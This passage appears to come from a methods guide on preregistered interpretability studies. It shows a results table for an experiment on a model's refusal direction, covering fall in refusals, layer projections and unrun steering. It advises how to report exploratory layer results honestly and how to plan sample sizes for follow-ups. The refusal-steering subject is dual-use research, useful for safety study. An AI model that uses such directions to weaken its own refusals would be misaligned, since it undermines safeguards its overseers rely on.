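| Fall in refusals | Registered gate | 40 points | Passed |
| Change in projection at layer 14 | Registered primary outcome | −0.25 (−0.51 to 0.01) | Inconclusive |
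| Steering along the direction | Registered, not run | The computing budget ran out | None |
| Change in projection at five other layers | Exploratory, after the primary result | Largest at layer 18: −0.38 (−0.64 to −0.12) | None |

The fifth row matters as much as the others because, without it, readers couldn't tell whether the researcher never ran the steering experiment or got an unwelcome result. Departures from the plan belong in the separate list of deviations, with a reference from each affected row.

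The last row will attract attention because its interval excludes zero. But if the true change were −0.25 at every layer and the errors were independent, the largest fall among five layers would average about −0.40, so −0.38 would be unremarkable. Correlated errors between layers would make the expected largest fall somewhat smaller. The report should say that layer 18 showed the largest change of the five layers examined afterwards, give the results for all five, and assign no verdict. If the abstract mentions layer 18, it must also include the word "exploratory", because many readers will read only the abstract.

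A follow-up needs its own registration and new requests. For C, the number of requests depends on the true change:

| True change | Verdict wanted | Requests for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible | About 95 |
| −0.5 | Supported | About 200 |
| −0.25 | Negligible | About 2,500 |

Two hundred requests would be a sensible choice because they would probably settle the question if the true change is near zero or at least 0.5. If the true change is close to −0.25, a second inconclusive result is likely, and the researcher may decide that an effect so close to the threshold isn't worth 2,500 requests. The first 60 requests should not count towards the new verdict, but the new report should still give both results. If the researcher now believes layer 18 is the right place to look, the new plan can make it the primary outcome, though the change there will probably be closer to zero than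 −0.38.

After D, the researcher needs to run another pilot to find a framing that works before writing a new plan. After E, the researcher needs more prompts to estimate the direction. Raising the expected split-half cosine from 0.41 to 0.80 would take about 230 prompts per class instead of 40. If the researcher checked the cosine before looking at any projections, they can record the larger prompt set as an amendment, estimate the direction again, and run the original test on the same 60 requests. Otherwise, they would have to write 60 new requests.
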